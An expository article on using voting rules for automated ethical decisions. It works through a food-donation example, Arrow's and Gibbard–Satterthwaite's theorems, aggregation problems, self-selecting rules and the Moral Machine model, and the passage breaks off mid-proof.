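# Choosing and combining voting rules for automated ethical decisions

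## How voting rules can decide an ethical question, and why they disagree

An automated ethical decision system is software that chooses among options when part of the choice is moral, such as which patient gets a kidney or which charity gets food. Some of these systems settle the moral part by treating many people's judgements about the options as votes and applying a voting rule, a procedure that turns the votes into a winner or a set of tied winners. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers study these procedures in social choice theory, which took its modern form in 1951 with a book by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

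Food donation is a good example because each decision is minor but the combined effect of many is large. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, takes calls from shops and other donors with surplus food, decides which food pantry, shelter or similar organisation should have it, and posts the trip on an app for volunteer drivers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) found in *WeBuildAI* that a dispatcher there could face more than 100 donations on a busy day and often took the convenient option. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The convenient option is usually the nearest one, and donors tend to be in wealthier areas. Sending food to the neediest organisation means longer drives, which makes volunteers harder to recruit. Better data on roads and incomes will not settle how many extra minutes of driving are justified to reach a neighbourhood with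 twice the poverty rate.

### Why designers turned to voting

A designer could choose the decision rule directly instead of using a vote. In Indiana, a programme called Food Drop redirects truckloads of rejected food to food banks, and its software, in use since April 2024, does not use voting. In *Automating Food Drop*, Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024) describe an algorithm that finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has so far received less food per person it serves. They prove that no driver travels more than three times as far as on the best route through a food bank, and that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below three while also giving a meaningful guarantee of fairness. In their tests on Indiana data, the average detour was 12%.

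The mathematics is strong, but it relies on the designers' definition of fairness, which is equal food for every food-insecure person. A vote is unnecessary where everyone accepts that definition, but the Pittsburgh organisation's donors, volunteers, staff and recipients did not agree on what was fair. They said that distance, income, access to fresh food, the size of the recipient organisation and the time since it last received a donation should count, and they weighted these factors differently.

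Moral philosophy does not give programmers a ready-made solution. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) considered how a machine could apply the three main Western traditions in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*. Rules about rights and duties are easy to implement but rigid. Maximising good consequences requires complex calculations that may go wrong. Virtue, the Aristotelian idea of good character, is opaque, and a machine could acquire it only through long training towards a target that nobody has specified. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argued in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that there is nothing to encode, because ethicists have debated for centuries without producing a formal statement of the true principles.

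Greene and colleagues looked to social choice theory for tools for combining the views of several people or machines. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) made the proposal concrete. They argued that a moral system need not declare one true answer where people disagree. One option was "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives".

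They also argued for voting on grounds that do not depend on disagreement being permanent. Individuals make idiosyncratic moral mistakes, and these may cancel out when many views are combined, so the group's decision could be better than any single member's. This is plausible when the mistakes are independent, but it fails when people share them. If every voter undervalues animal shelters, even a good voting rule will produce decisions that give shelters too little weight. Greene and colleagues had already raised a version of this problem, warning that aggregating preferences alone can produce outcomes that breach ethical principles. They proposed hard constraints that no set of preferences could override. Voting is therefore best suited to the questions that remain once such constraints are in place, and the trade-off between need and driving time seems to be one of them.

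A panel also cannot meet 100 times a day, so virtual democracy predicts how each person would vote on a case and then applies a voting rule to the predicted votes. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes an application of this method to food donations. Each participant compared roughly 100 pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as distance and time since the last donation. An algorithm learned a separate model of each participant's preferences from these answers. When a donation comes in, each model ranks all the available recipients, of which there may be hundreds, and the voting rule merges the rankings into one.

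*Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists self-driving cars, food rescue and kidney exchange as applications of the approach. The kidney work fits less well because, as Noothigattu and colleagues point out, it did not hold a vote. It used survey answers to give weights to types of patient, then used the weights to break ties. Noothigattu and colleagues' own system, for self-driving cars, does hold a vote. The food rescue study is still the standard illustration, and Procaccia's Harvard lecture slides, *Social Choice and AI* (2026), use it to teach virtual democracy. The automation in that study was partial, since the software that Lee and colleagues built showed a dispatcher the top twelve organisations and the dispatcher made the final choice.

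### Eleven votes and two winners

Suppose now that the software has to send a donation to one of three organisations, *a*, *b* or *c*, with no dispatcher to overrule it. Social choice theorists call the options alternatives, and they call all the votes in one case a profile. Here is a profile of eleven voters.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
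| 2 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 3 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 2 | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Seven well-known rules give these results:

| Rule | What wins | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | *a* 4, *b* 5, *c* 2 | *b* |
| Veto | Fewest last places | *a* 3, *b* 2, *c* 6 | *b* |
| Borda count | Most points, at one point per voter for every alternative ranked lower | *a* 12, *b* 14, *c* 7 | *b* |
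| Copeland | Most head-to-head majority wins (a tie counts half) | *a* 2, *b* 1, *c* 0 | *a* |
| Minimax | Mildest worst defeat head to head | *a* unbeaten, *b* loses 5 to 6, *c* loses 2 to 9 | *a* |
| Instant run-off | Last one standing, when the alternative with fewest first places drops out in each round and its votes pass to the next choice | *c* drops out, then *a* 6, *b* 5 | *a* |
| Kemeny | Top of the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters | *a*, *b*, *c* has 12; the runner-up *b*, *a*, *c* has 13 | *a* |

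Plurality, veto and Borda are scoring rules: each gives points for positions in a ranking and picks the highest total. One might suspect that *b* wins under them only because of the particular points they use. It does not. Give 1 point for a first place, 0 for a last place and any number *s* between 0 and 1 for a second place. Since *a* and *b* each come second four times and *c* three times, the totals are

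- *a*: 4 + 4*s*
- *b*: 5 + 4*s*
- *c*: 2 + 3*s*

and *b* is one point ahead of *a* whatever *s* may be. Plurality is the case *s* = 0, Borda is equivalent to *s* = ½, and veto to *s* = 1.

Head to head, though, *a* beats both *b* and *c* by 6 to 5. An alternative that beats every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed the test. Copeland, minimax and Kemeny are Condorcet rules, which pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Instant run-off also picks *a* here, but it belongs to neither family. Suppose two voters rank the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, and one ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*. The Condorcet winner is *b*, but instant run-off eliminates it in the first round because it has the fewest first places.

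An alternative's Borda score equals the total number of votes it gets across all its head-to-head contests. For *a* that is 6 + 6 = 12, and for *b* it is 5 + 9 = 14. So *b* loses narrowly to *a* but has the higher Borda score because it beats *c* by 9 to 2. Copeland counts that win the same as a 6-to-5 win. The rules therefore differ on whether the size of *b*'s win against *c* should affect the choice between *a* and *b*.

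There are reasonable arguments for both *a* and *b*. Six of the eleven voters prefer *a* to *b*, so if the food goes to *b*, they can fairly complain that a majority preferred another available option. And if *c* had withdrawn because its freezer was full, *a* would have won under every rule in the table. But *b* has more first places and fewer last places, and giving the food to *a* gives three voters their worst outcome, though nobody can tell from a ranking how bad that outcome is for them. The Pittsburgh software used the Borda count, so on this profile it would have put *b* at the top of the dispatcher's list.

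Two other rules, approval voting and random dictatorship, will matter later. In approval voting, each voter approves the alternatives they find acceptable, and the one with the most approvals wins, so the eleven rankings alone do not determine the result. If everyone approves only their favourite, *b* wins by 5 to 4. If the two *b*, *a*, *c* voters and the two *c*, *a*, *b* voters approve their top two while the rest approve only their favourite, *a* wins by 8 to 5. Random dictatorship picks a voter at random and selects that voter's first choice. It is a lottery rule, meaning that it returns probabilities, here 4/11 for *a*, 5/11 for *b* and 2/11 for *c*.

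### Majorities that run in a circle

The case for *a* leaned on its being a Condorcet winner, and there may not be one. Take three voters with the rankings

- *a*, *b*, *c*
- *b*, *c*, *a*
- *c*, *a*, *b*

Two of the three voters prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever organisation gets the food, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative.

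Changing one vote in the eleven-vote profile creates a cycle. If one of the two *b*, *a*, *c* voters swaps *a* and *c*, then *c* beats *a* by 6 to 5, while *a* still beats *b* by 6 to 5 and *b* still beats *c* by 9 to 2. The Condorcet rules, which all picked *a* before the change, no longer give a clear answer. Copeland returns a three-way tie, since each alternative has one win, and minimax and Kemeny tie *a* with *b*. Instant run-off still picks *a*, and Borda still picks *b*, by 14 points to 11. A designer who prefers rules based on majority contests therefore also needs a plan for cycles, such as a tie-breaking order or a second rule.

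### What Arrow proved

It would be convenient if some cleverer rule avoided all of these troubles. Arrow proved that none can, given a short list of demands. His theorem concerns procedures that turn a profile into a collective ranking, and in the version that became standard after he revised his book in 1963 it runs as follows. With at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters (two or more), no procedure meets all four of these conditions:

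- **Unrestricted domain.** For every possible profile, the procedure returns a complete and transitive ranking of the alternatives, perhaps with ties. Transitive means that if *x* ranks at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then *x* ranks at least as high as *z*.
- **Pareto.** If every voter ranks *x* above *y*, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each voter orders *x* and *y*.
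- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose preference for one alternative over another always becomes the collective preference, whatever the others think.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies the last three conditions but fails the first because majority preferences can form cycles. The Borda count always gives a ranking but fails independence. In the example, suppose the three voters who ranked *b*, *c*, *a* switch to *b*, *a*, *c*. They still rank *b* above *a*, so no voter's preference between the two has changed. But *a* now has 15 points and *b* has 14, so the winner has changed.

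Independence has some appeal for a donation system, since it would be odd for the choice between two pantries to depend on what people think of a third. The counterargument is that the third pantry's position carries information. Ranking *c* between *b* and *a* is weak evidence that a voter sees a larger gap between *b* and *a* than a voter who ranks them next to each other. Anyone who finds this convincing will not mind much that Borda fails independence.

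The theorem leaves several options. It does not apply when there are only two alternatives, and majority rule does very well in that case. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and, when an alternative gains support, breaks any tie in its favour and never changes the result against it.

Another way is to rule out some profiles. Suppose the alternatives lie along a single line, such as distance, and every voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. Then an odd number of voters cannot produce a majority cycle, and among any three alternatives, at least one is never ranked last of the three. In the eleven-vote profile, each of the three alternatives is ranked last by some voter, so no such line exists. There is little reason to expect one when the choice involves weighing need against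 distance.

A designer can also use more than rankings. The Pittsburgh models compute a numerical score for each organisation before ranking them, and a designer could add up these scores. But the scores come from choices between pairs, and their scale reflects how consistently a person chose, which is a poor guide to how much that person cares.

Arrow's result means that every voting rule involves a trade-off, and a designer has to say what can be given up in the case at hand. It does not show that all voting is arbitrary, although some people read it that way. Kahng and colleagues likewise conclude that no voting rule is perfect, so the right one often depends on the context.

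### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

Software that sends out a donation needs only a winner, not a full ranking, but rules that return only a winner are also limited by a theorem. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved it independently, confirming a conjecture that Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson had made in 1961. The theorem applies to any rule that picks exactly one winner, without chance, from every possible profile of rankings, provided that at least three alternatives can each win under some profile. If no voter can ever get a result that he or she prefers by submitting a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

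Reversing the change of votes that showed Borda failing independence shows how voters can gain by lying. Suppose that the three voters who submitted *b*, *c*, *a* actually prefer the order *b*, *a*, *c*. If they all vote honestly, *a* gets the donation by 15 points to 14. If one of them ranks *a* last instead, *a* and *b* tie at 14, and *b* wins if ties go to *b*. If two of them do this, *b* wins without a tie-break.

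Gibbard also proved a more general theorem that covers grades, approvals and any other kind of message a voter might send. Unless the rule is a dictatorship or chooses between only two outcomes, a voter's best ballot will sometimes depend on what the others do. Choosing at random can avoid this. Under random dictatorship, a voter can only lose by naming a false favourite, because the ballot matters only if that voter is drawn. The drawback is that an unpopular option can win. In the example, *c* gets the food with probability 2/11, although six of the eleven voters rank it last.

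The theorem guarantees that in some profile a voter can gain by lying, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or how much the voter would need to know about the other votes to find such a lie. In virtual democracy, the ballots also come from models, which have no stake in the result. A volunteer who wanted shorter drives would have to exaggerate earlier, while answering the comparisons that train the model, without knowing which donations or rival organisations will come up later. A well-targeted lie is therefore harder to construct than in an election. The volunteer could still lie crudely, for example by always choosing the nearer recipient, and if the model learns that lie, it will be repeated in every decision the system makes.

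## Deciding who votes, what a vote contains and who picks the rule

Somebody had to decide that the eleven people would vote, and that each would submit a ranking, before anyone could compare rules on their votes. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts such decisions into three groups: standing (whose ethical views count), measurement (how the system finds out what those views are) and aggregation (how it combines them). He argues that designers have to make all of these decisions at the outset and cannot "let the AI figure it out". Even if a system held a vote on who should vote, its initial design would determine who took part in that vote. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

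### Whose views count

The choice of voters can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the three people who ranked the organisations *b*, *c*, *a* are volunteer drivers, and the designer gives drivers no vote. On the remaining eight ballots, all seven rules in the earlier table pick *a*. If the designer lets the drivers vote but leaves out the two people who ranked *c* first, all seven rules pick *b*.

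Baum's main example is a driverless car that learns its driving style from its occupants. It may well drive faster than the people breathing its exhaust would like, and those people have no standing. Children are a harder case. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, but leaving them out may do little damage because their parents care about them. Future generations have weaker protection, since people generally give less weight to the distant future. Livestock have none if farm robots learn their values only from humans. If a cow or an unborn person does have standing, the designer has to choose a proxy to vote for them. A food pantry that votes on behalf of the households it serves is also a proxy.

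Giving people standing does not guarantee them equal influence. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, and a small group who wrote often taught it obscenities. The food donation study avoided this problem because it used a separate model for each person, so someone who answered twice as many questions would still have had one vote.

### How to find out what people think

People's views are hard to measure because they are not always consistent. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Much of this spread seems to come from how the researchers measured the rate. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, while a car that asks her how she ought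 to drive will save fuel, and either way of driving could be taken as her real view.

The same choice arises with food donations. Software trained on the Pittsburgh dispatchers' past decisions would have learned to favour convenient recipients, whereas the paired comparisons recorded what people thought should matter. Using the comparisons was reasonable, but it was also a moral choice, because the designers put people's stated principles ahead of the organisation's habits.

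Some AI theorists would rather measure what people would want after ideal reflection. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong. Whatever the method, someone may tamper with what it measures. Baum warns in a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), that people could manipulate a society's values to bias the systems that follow them.

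### Three kinds of aggregation

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate three operations that are easy to confuse:

- **Value aggregation** combines the morally relevant features of an option into one evaluation.
- **Uncertainty aggregation** combines evaluations across the situations and moral views that might be correct.
- **Social aggregation** combines the judgements of different people, and this is where voting rules belong.

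Their example is a content moderation system deciding whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. They mark each option as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or neutral (0) on three features.

| | Shows a naked child | Is in the public domain | Is a historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | 0 | − |
| Keep the post | − | + | + |

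Counting the pluses favours keeping the post by 2 to 1. If the system instead considers only the most decisive feature of each option, and takes these to be the loss of history for removal and the child's nakedness for keeping, both options get a minus and they tie. Requiring at least two favourable features permits only keeping the post, and letting any unfavourable feature veto an option permits neither. The result therefore depends on how the features are assessed, even before anyone votes.

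The system may also be unsure who will see the post or which moral view is right. Baum and Slavkovik handle this by taking an expected value:

*u*(*a*) = Σ Pr(*c*, *v*) · *v*(*a*, *c*)

Here *a* is an option, *c* is a possible context, *v* is a way of valuing options, and Pr(*c*, *v*) is the probability that this context and this way of valuing are the right ones. Suppose that keeping the post scores 4 and removing it scores 3 if the readers are adults following the news, but 0 and 5 if they are children. If the probability of the adult audience is 0.7, keeping the post has an expected score of 2.8 and removing it 3.6. The post is therefore removed, even though adults are the more likely audience and keeping it scores higher for them.

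If the platform puts the question to a vote, each voter still has to weigh the child's dignity against the historical record, so the value aggregation moves into the voters' heads. The platform also has to decide who votes, and whether Phan Thi Kim Phúc, the girl in the photograph, who is still alive, should have a special say. Baum and Slavkovik therefore argue that social aggregation only relocates moral commitments, often to where they are harder to see.

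They direct the argument against Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, who proposed in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that AI developers use social choice theory to deal with conflicting human judgements. The two positions are closer than this suggests, because Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues treat who should give feedback, and in what form, as part of the problem the field has to solve.

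Relocating a moral decision can also be useful. Drivers and pantry staff who cannot agree on how many minutes of driving a poor neighbourhood is worth may still agree that each of them should have one vote. They can also check a published list of voters more easily than a set of weights inside a program. Seth Baum concedes that social choice can at least reduce how much designers impose their own views. The relocation argument still succeeds against a designer who holds a vote to avoid taking any moral position. It also weakens the hope that individual mistakes will cancel out because, as Baum points out, calling the group's decision better requires some standard other than the group's own views.

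Some questions may not belong in a vote. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that individuals should have the final say on certain matters. For example, if someone wants their own phone to block nude images, the majority's view of "Napalm Girl" is irrelevant.

### What a ballot can carry

The form of the ballot limits which rules a designer can use. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) classifies rules by the information they need and by whether they compare one voter's scores with another's. The table below extends this classification to pairwise comparisons and linked judgements.

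| Ballot | Rules that can use it | Comparison between voters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons, pooled over voters | Copeland, minimax, Kemeny, and Borda if every pair has equal coverage | None |
| Rankings | All seven rules in the earlier table, and random dictatorship | None |
| Approvals | Approval voting | None in the count, though voters may set different standards for a "yes" |
| Utilities or grades | Range voting (highest total or average), majority judgement (highest median), leximin (best result for the least satisfied voter) | For range voting, one point must mean the same difference for everyone; for the other two, a given grade must mean the same level |
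| Yes/no judgements on linked propositions | Majority on every proposition, on the premises only, or on the conclusion only | None |

Pooling comparisons loses information. In the eleven-vote profile, two voters rank *b*, *a*, *c* and two rank *c*, *a*, *b*. These orders are opposites, so the four votes cancel in every head-to-head count. If two *a*, *b*, *c* voters and two *c*, *b*, *a* voters replace them, every head-to-head result stays the same, because these votes also cancel. But *a* now has six first places and *b* has three, so the plurality winner changes from *b* to *a*. A designer who has kept only the pooled comparisons cannot tell the two profiles apart, and so cannot use plurality.

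Developers of language models rely heavily on pairwise comparisons. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the answers to score responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard training method ranks responses by their Borda scores, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. Many developers first clean the data by replacing conflicting answers with the majority's answer, which changes the voting rule and produces the Copeland ranking instead. If our eleven voters were judging three responses and compared every pair equally often, the first method would favour *b* and the second would favour *a*.

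Utilities carry the most information but require the most assumptions. Suppose the six voters who prefer *a* to *b* each score it one point higher, and the other five each score *b* two points higher. Then *b* wins on total points, by 10 to 6. But if those five use larger numbers than everyone else for the same strength of preference, halving their scores corrects for it, and *a* wins by 6 to 5. The ballots don't show which interpretation is right. Laslier is willing to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and thinks that a strong preference held by 49% should outweigh a slight one held by 51%. Dan Felsenthal, another voting theorist, considers such comparisons impossible. Another difficulty, described by Seth Baum, is that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything else. If one person's ban on pollution and another's right to drive as they please both have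 infinite weight, no total exists, and capping the weights misrepresents both people.

### Three judges and a contract

A vote on linked propositions can produce a contradiction even when every voter is consistent. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Suppose three judges hear a case in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
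|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but also that the defendant is not liable. A donation panel could contradict itself in the same way if it voted separately on whether a pantry is needy enough, whether it can store the food, and whether it should therefore get the donation.

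Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When people vote on two independent propositions and their conjunction, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, treats all voters alike, and decides each proposition by the same method, using only the votes on that proposition.

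The usual remedies stop treating every proposition the same way. The defendant is liable if the court votes only on the premises and deduces the conclusion, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. Voting on the premises gives the court reasons that support its decision, which suits a system that has to explain its decisions. But it overrides two of the three judges on the question that matters to the defendant, and it can reward dishonesty. If Judge 2 cares mainly about the verdict, he or she could change it by denying that there was a contract.

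### A vote among voting theorists

One way to choose a voting rule is to ask people who study them. At the end of a workshop in Normandy in the summer of 2010, participants voted on the best rule for electing the mayor of their own town. Laslier, who took part, reported that 22 voters chose among 18 rules. Each voter could approve as many rules as they liked, and they approved 3.55 on average.

| Rule | Approvals |
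|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 |
| Instant run-off | 10 |
| Copeland | 9 |
| Kemeny | 8 |
| Two-round majority | 6 |
| Coombs (a run-off that eliminates whichever candidate has most last places) | 6 |
| Minimax | 5 |
| Majority judgement | 5 |
| Borda | 4 |
| Plurality | 0 |

The other eight rules had three approvals or fewer. Approval voting was the only rule that more than half the experts approved. The vote was itself held by approval voting, but this is less suspicious than it looks, because approval voting also beats every other rule head-to-head on the same ballots. Eight people approved approval voting and not instant run-off, while three did the reverse, and that gap of five equals the gap between the two rules' totals. The same holds for every pair, so on approval ballots the option with the most approvals also wins the head-to-head contests.

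Rankings might have given a different result. Felsenthal, who believes that a Condorcet winner must always be elected, ranked approval voting 16th out of 18, two places below plurality. Nicolaus Tideman thought an approval vote was a reasonable way to gauge support, but that deciding which rule is best needed more time and a ranking.

The vote is better evidence that plurality is a bad way to settle ethical questions than that approval voting is a good one. Some participants had a large electorate in mind and others a city council. Several chose approval voting because it is simple to explain and count, which matters less when software fills in and counts the ballots. Moshé Machover approved only Condorcet rules because he thought that a higher principle must govern the choice of a rule and took that principle to be majority rule. But other participants rejected his principle, and voting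 on principles would also require choosing a voting rule.

### Rules that vote themselves out

This regress would be harmless if a good rule always chose itself. Semih Koray's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000) turns that idea into a test. Voters who care only about outcomes will prefer whichever rule picks the alternative they like better, so their votes on the alternatives determine their votes on the rules. A rule is self-selective if it picks itself when applied to those votes on the rules. Voters are indifferent between two rules that pick the same alternative, and the rule being tested passes if it wins under at least one way of breaking such ties.

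The Borda count fails this test on the eleven votes if Copeland is its only rival. Six of the eleven voters prefer Copeland's winner, *a*, to Borda's, *b*, and a Borda count with two options is a majority vote, so Copeland wins 6 to 5. With all seven rules on the ballot, the result depends on how voters handle ties. If they split points equally among rules that pick the same winner, each rule that picks *a* gets 34.5 points and each that picks *b* gets 31, so Borda loses again. But if they all rank Borda first among the rules that pick *b* and split points equally among the other tied rules, Borda wins with 42 points.

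Passing the test in one case may mean very little. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example with 19 voters and four alternatives in which Borda, a Condorcet rule, a run-off and plurality each pick a different alternative. The votes on the four rules then exactly match the votes on the four alternatives, so each rule elects itself and the vote doesn't decide between them.

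Koray proved that only a dictatorship passes for every profile and every set of rival rules. The theorem covers rules that ignore the alternatives' names and pick any alternative that everyone ranks first. The three-voter cycle from the previous section shows why ordinary rules fail. Suppose the current rule picks *a* and the rival rule picks the third voter's favorite, *c*. Two of the three voters prefer *c* to *a*, so a majority votes to make the third voter a dictator. If the current rule picks *b* or *c*, a majority prefers the first or the second voter, respectively, as dictator.

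A theorem in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) shows that limiting the ballot to one rival at a time does not help. It does help to consider only profiles in which one alternative beats each of the others by a strict majority. Picking that alternative is then the only self-selective method that treats all voters and all alternatives alike and respects unanimity. This supports Condorcet rules, but it offers no guidance when majority preferences form a cycle.

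Koray and Slinko instead limited the rivals by imagining a constitution that bans inefficient rules, meaning rules that sometimes pick an alternative when everyone prefers another. They showed that some non-dictatorial rules then pass, but the familiar ones still fail. A dictatorship is efficient because it always picks the dictator's favourite, so the constitution would still allow the dictatorial rivals that defeated majority voting in the three-voter example.

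### What could stop the regress

For a single case, a shortlist of two rules is enough. All seven rules in the earlier table become majority voting when there are two options, and May's theorem is a good reason to accept the result. Countries often choose electoral systems this way. Switzerland in 1918, New Zealand in 1993 and the United Kingdom in 2011 each held a referendum between the existing system and one alternative, and the first two replaced it. But if majority preferences among three rules form a cycle, whoever chooses the two finalists can decide which rule wins.

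The vote on rules is useful only if it comes before the cases and covers many of them. If the panel chose between Borda and Copeland after seeing each set of ballots, it would in effect be choosing between *a* and *b*, and the rules would be unnecessary. Voting beforehand makes voters think about how a rule will generally behave, but a driver still knows that he is a driver and may prefer a rule that favours drivers. Laslier and his co-authors note in work on electoral reform that parties and voters tend to favour the rule that serves their interests.

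Schmidtlein and Endriss proposed doing without a fixed rule in *Voting by Axioms* (2023). For each profile, their method looks for the most appealing set of principles that together imply a single winner, and picks that winner. On the eleven votes, the principle that a Condorcet winner should win is enough to select *a*. This lets the system give a reason with every decision. But somebody has to decide which principles are most appealing, and people who prefer *b* are likely to disagree with people who prefer *a*.

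A more practical answer is to use one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) studied groups that vote yes or no on proposals, which pass if they get a set quota of yes votes. They call a constitution self-stable if the group, following its own amendment procedure, would not vote to change the quota. They proved that self-stable constitutions always exist, but that for many groups, none uses the same quota for both ordinary decisions and amendments.

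Take a panel of five whose members independently support a typical proposal with probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5. Each member wants the outcome to match his or her own vote as often as possible. Working out these chances for every quota shows that the first three members like a quota of two best, the fourth likes three and the fifth likes four. If the same quota also applies to amendments, nothing holds:

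| Quota for everything | Who votes to change it |
|---|---|
| 1 | All five prefer 2, and one vote is enough |
| 2 | The fourth and fifth members prefer 3, and two votes are enough |
| 3 | The first three members prefer 2, and three votes are enough |
| 4 | The first four members prefer 3, and four votes are enough |
| 5 | All five prefer 4 |

The panel would switch between quotas of two and three indefinitely. If it requires three votes for ordinary business but four to change the quota, the quota stays at three, because only three members want a lower one and only one wants a higher one. Barberà and Jackson's model covers yes-or-no proposals, so it doesn't show whether a food charity should use Borda or Copeland. But the charity can apply the same idea by letting its panel replace the voting rule only with a larger majority than the rule itself requires. This protects the first rule from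 constant revision, so it is more important that whoever chooses it, before any panel has voted, can give good reasons for the choice.

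## Checking whether the choice of rule changes the decision

The choice of rule would need little justification if all the plausible rules made the same decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the plausible rules agree in the system they built for self-driving cars. But their system merges the voters' models into one before it applies a rule, and merging them can also change the decision.

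### One model for 1.3 million voters

The system chooses among bad outcomes when a car's brakes have failed and no technical or legal consideration has already determined the choice. The data come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two outcomes in each of 13 such dilemmas per session. Noothigattu and colleagues describe an outcome by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many belong to each of 20 character types (such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete or a dog), and how many there are in total. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 per voter.

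Using these answers, they learned a separate model of each voter. The model has a coefficient for each feature, and it scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by its coefficient and adding up the results. This score, written *μ*, is the outcome's mode utility. Since people do not always answer consistently, the model also includes random noise. On any given occasion, the utility of an outcome *x* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance ½, independently of the other outcomes. The probability that the voter prefers *x* to *z* is then

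P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*z*))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84%, and a gap of 2 gives 98%. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which dates from work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Fitting it means finding the coefficients that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

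The third step was to average the 1.3 million lists of coefficients into a single list, which defines the summary model. A car with failed brakes has a split second to decide, too little time to run every voter's model.

The summary model still contains noise, so it gives a probability to every possible ranking of any finite set of alternatives. Such a model is called a permutation process. The process is consistent if deleting an alternative from the rankings gives the same probabilities as leaving it out from the start. In the fourth step, the system treats each ranking's probability as the share of voters who hold that ranking, and applies a voting rule to the resulting profile.

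Applying a voting rule directly would be slow because ten alternatives have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and even one ranking's probability is hard to compute under the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The system instead picks the alternative with the highest mode utility. This shortcut is valid because any ordinary voting rule would accept that alternative.

### Why the rules agree

The theorem covers every rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic, including plurality, veto, Borda, Copeland and minimax. An anonymous rule treats all voters equally, and a neutral rule treats all alternatives equally. Under a monotonic rule, if a winner moves up in some rankings, it still wins and no alternative that was losing becomes a winner.

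The proof uses a relation called swap-dominance. Alternative *a* swap-dominates *b* if every ranking that puts *a* above *b* has at least as much weight as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. The table below shows whether this holds in the eleven-vote profile and in a sixty-vote profile from the Plackett–Luce model, which the theorem also covers. That model gives each alternative a weight, here 3 for *a*, 2 for *b* and 1 for *c*. It fills first place by drawing an alternative with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the rest in the same way.

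| Rankings compared | Sixty votes from the model | Eleven votes |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* against *b*, *a*, *c* | 20 to 15 | 4 to 2 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* against *b*, *c*, *a* | 10 to 5 | 0 to 3 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* against *c*, *b*, *a* | 6 to 4 | 2 to 0 |

Among the sixty votes, *a* swap-dominates *b*, and all seven rules from the earlier table pick *a*. Among the eleven, three voters rank *b*, *c*, *a* and none rank *a*, *c*, *b*, so neither *a* nor *b* swap-dominates the other.

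The proof has two parts. The first shows that if *μ*(*a*) is at least as high as *μ*(*b*), then *a* swap-dominates *b*. Take two utility levels, *u* and a lower one *v*. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the probability density for *a* having *u* and *b* having *v*, divided by the density for the reverse, is

exp(2(*u* − *v*)(*μ*(*a*) − *μ*(*b*)))

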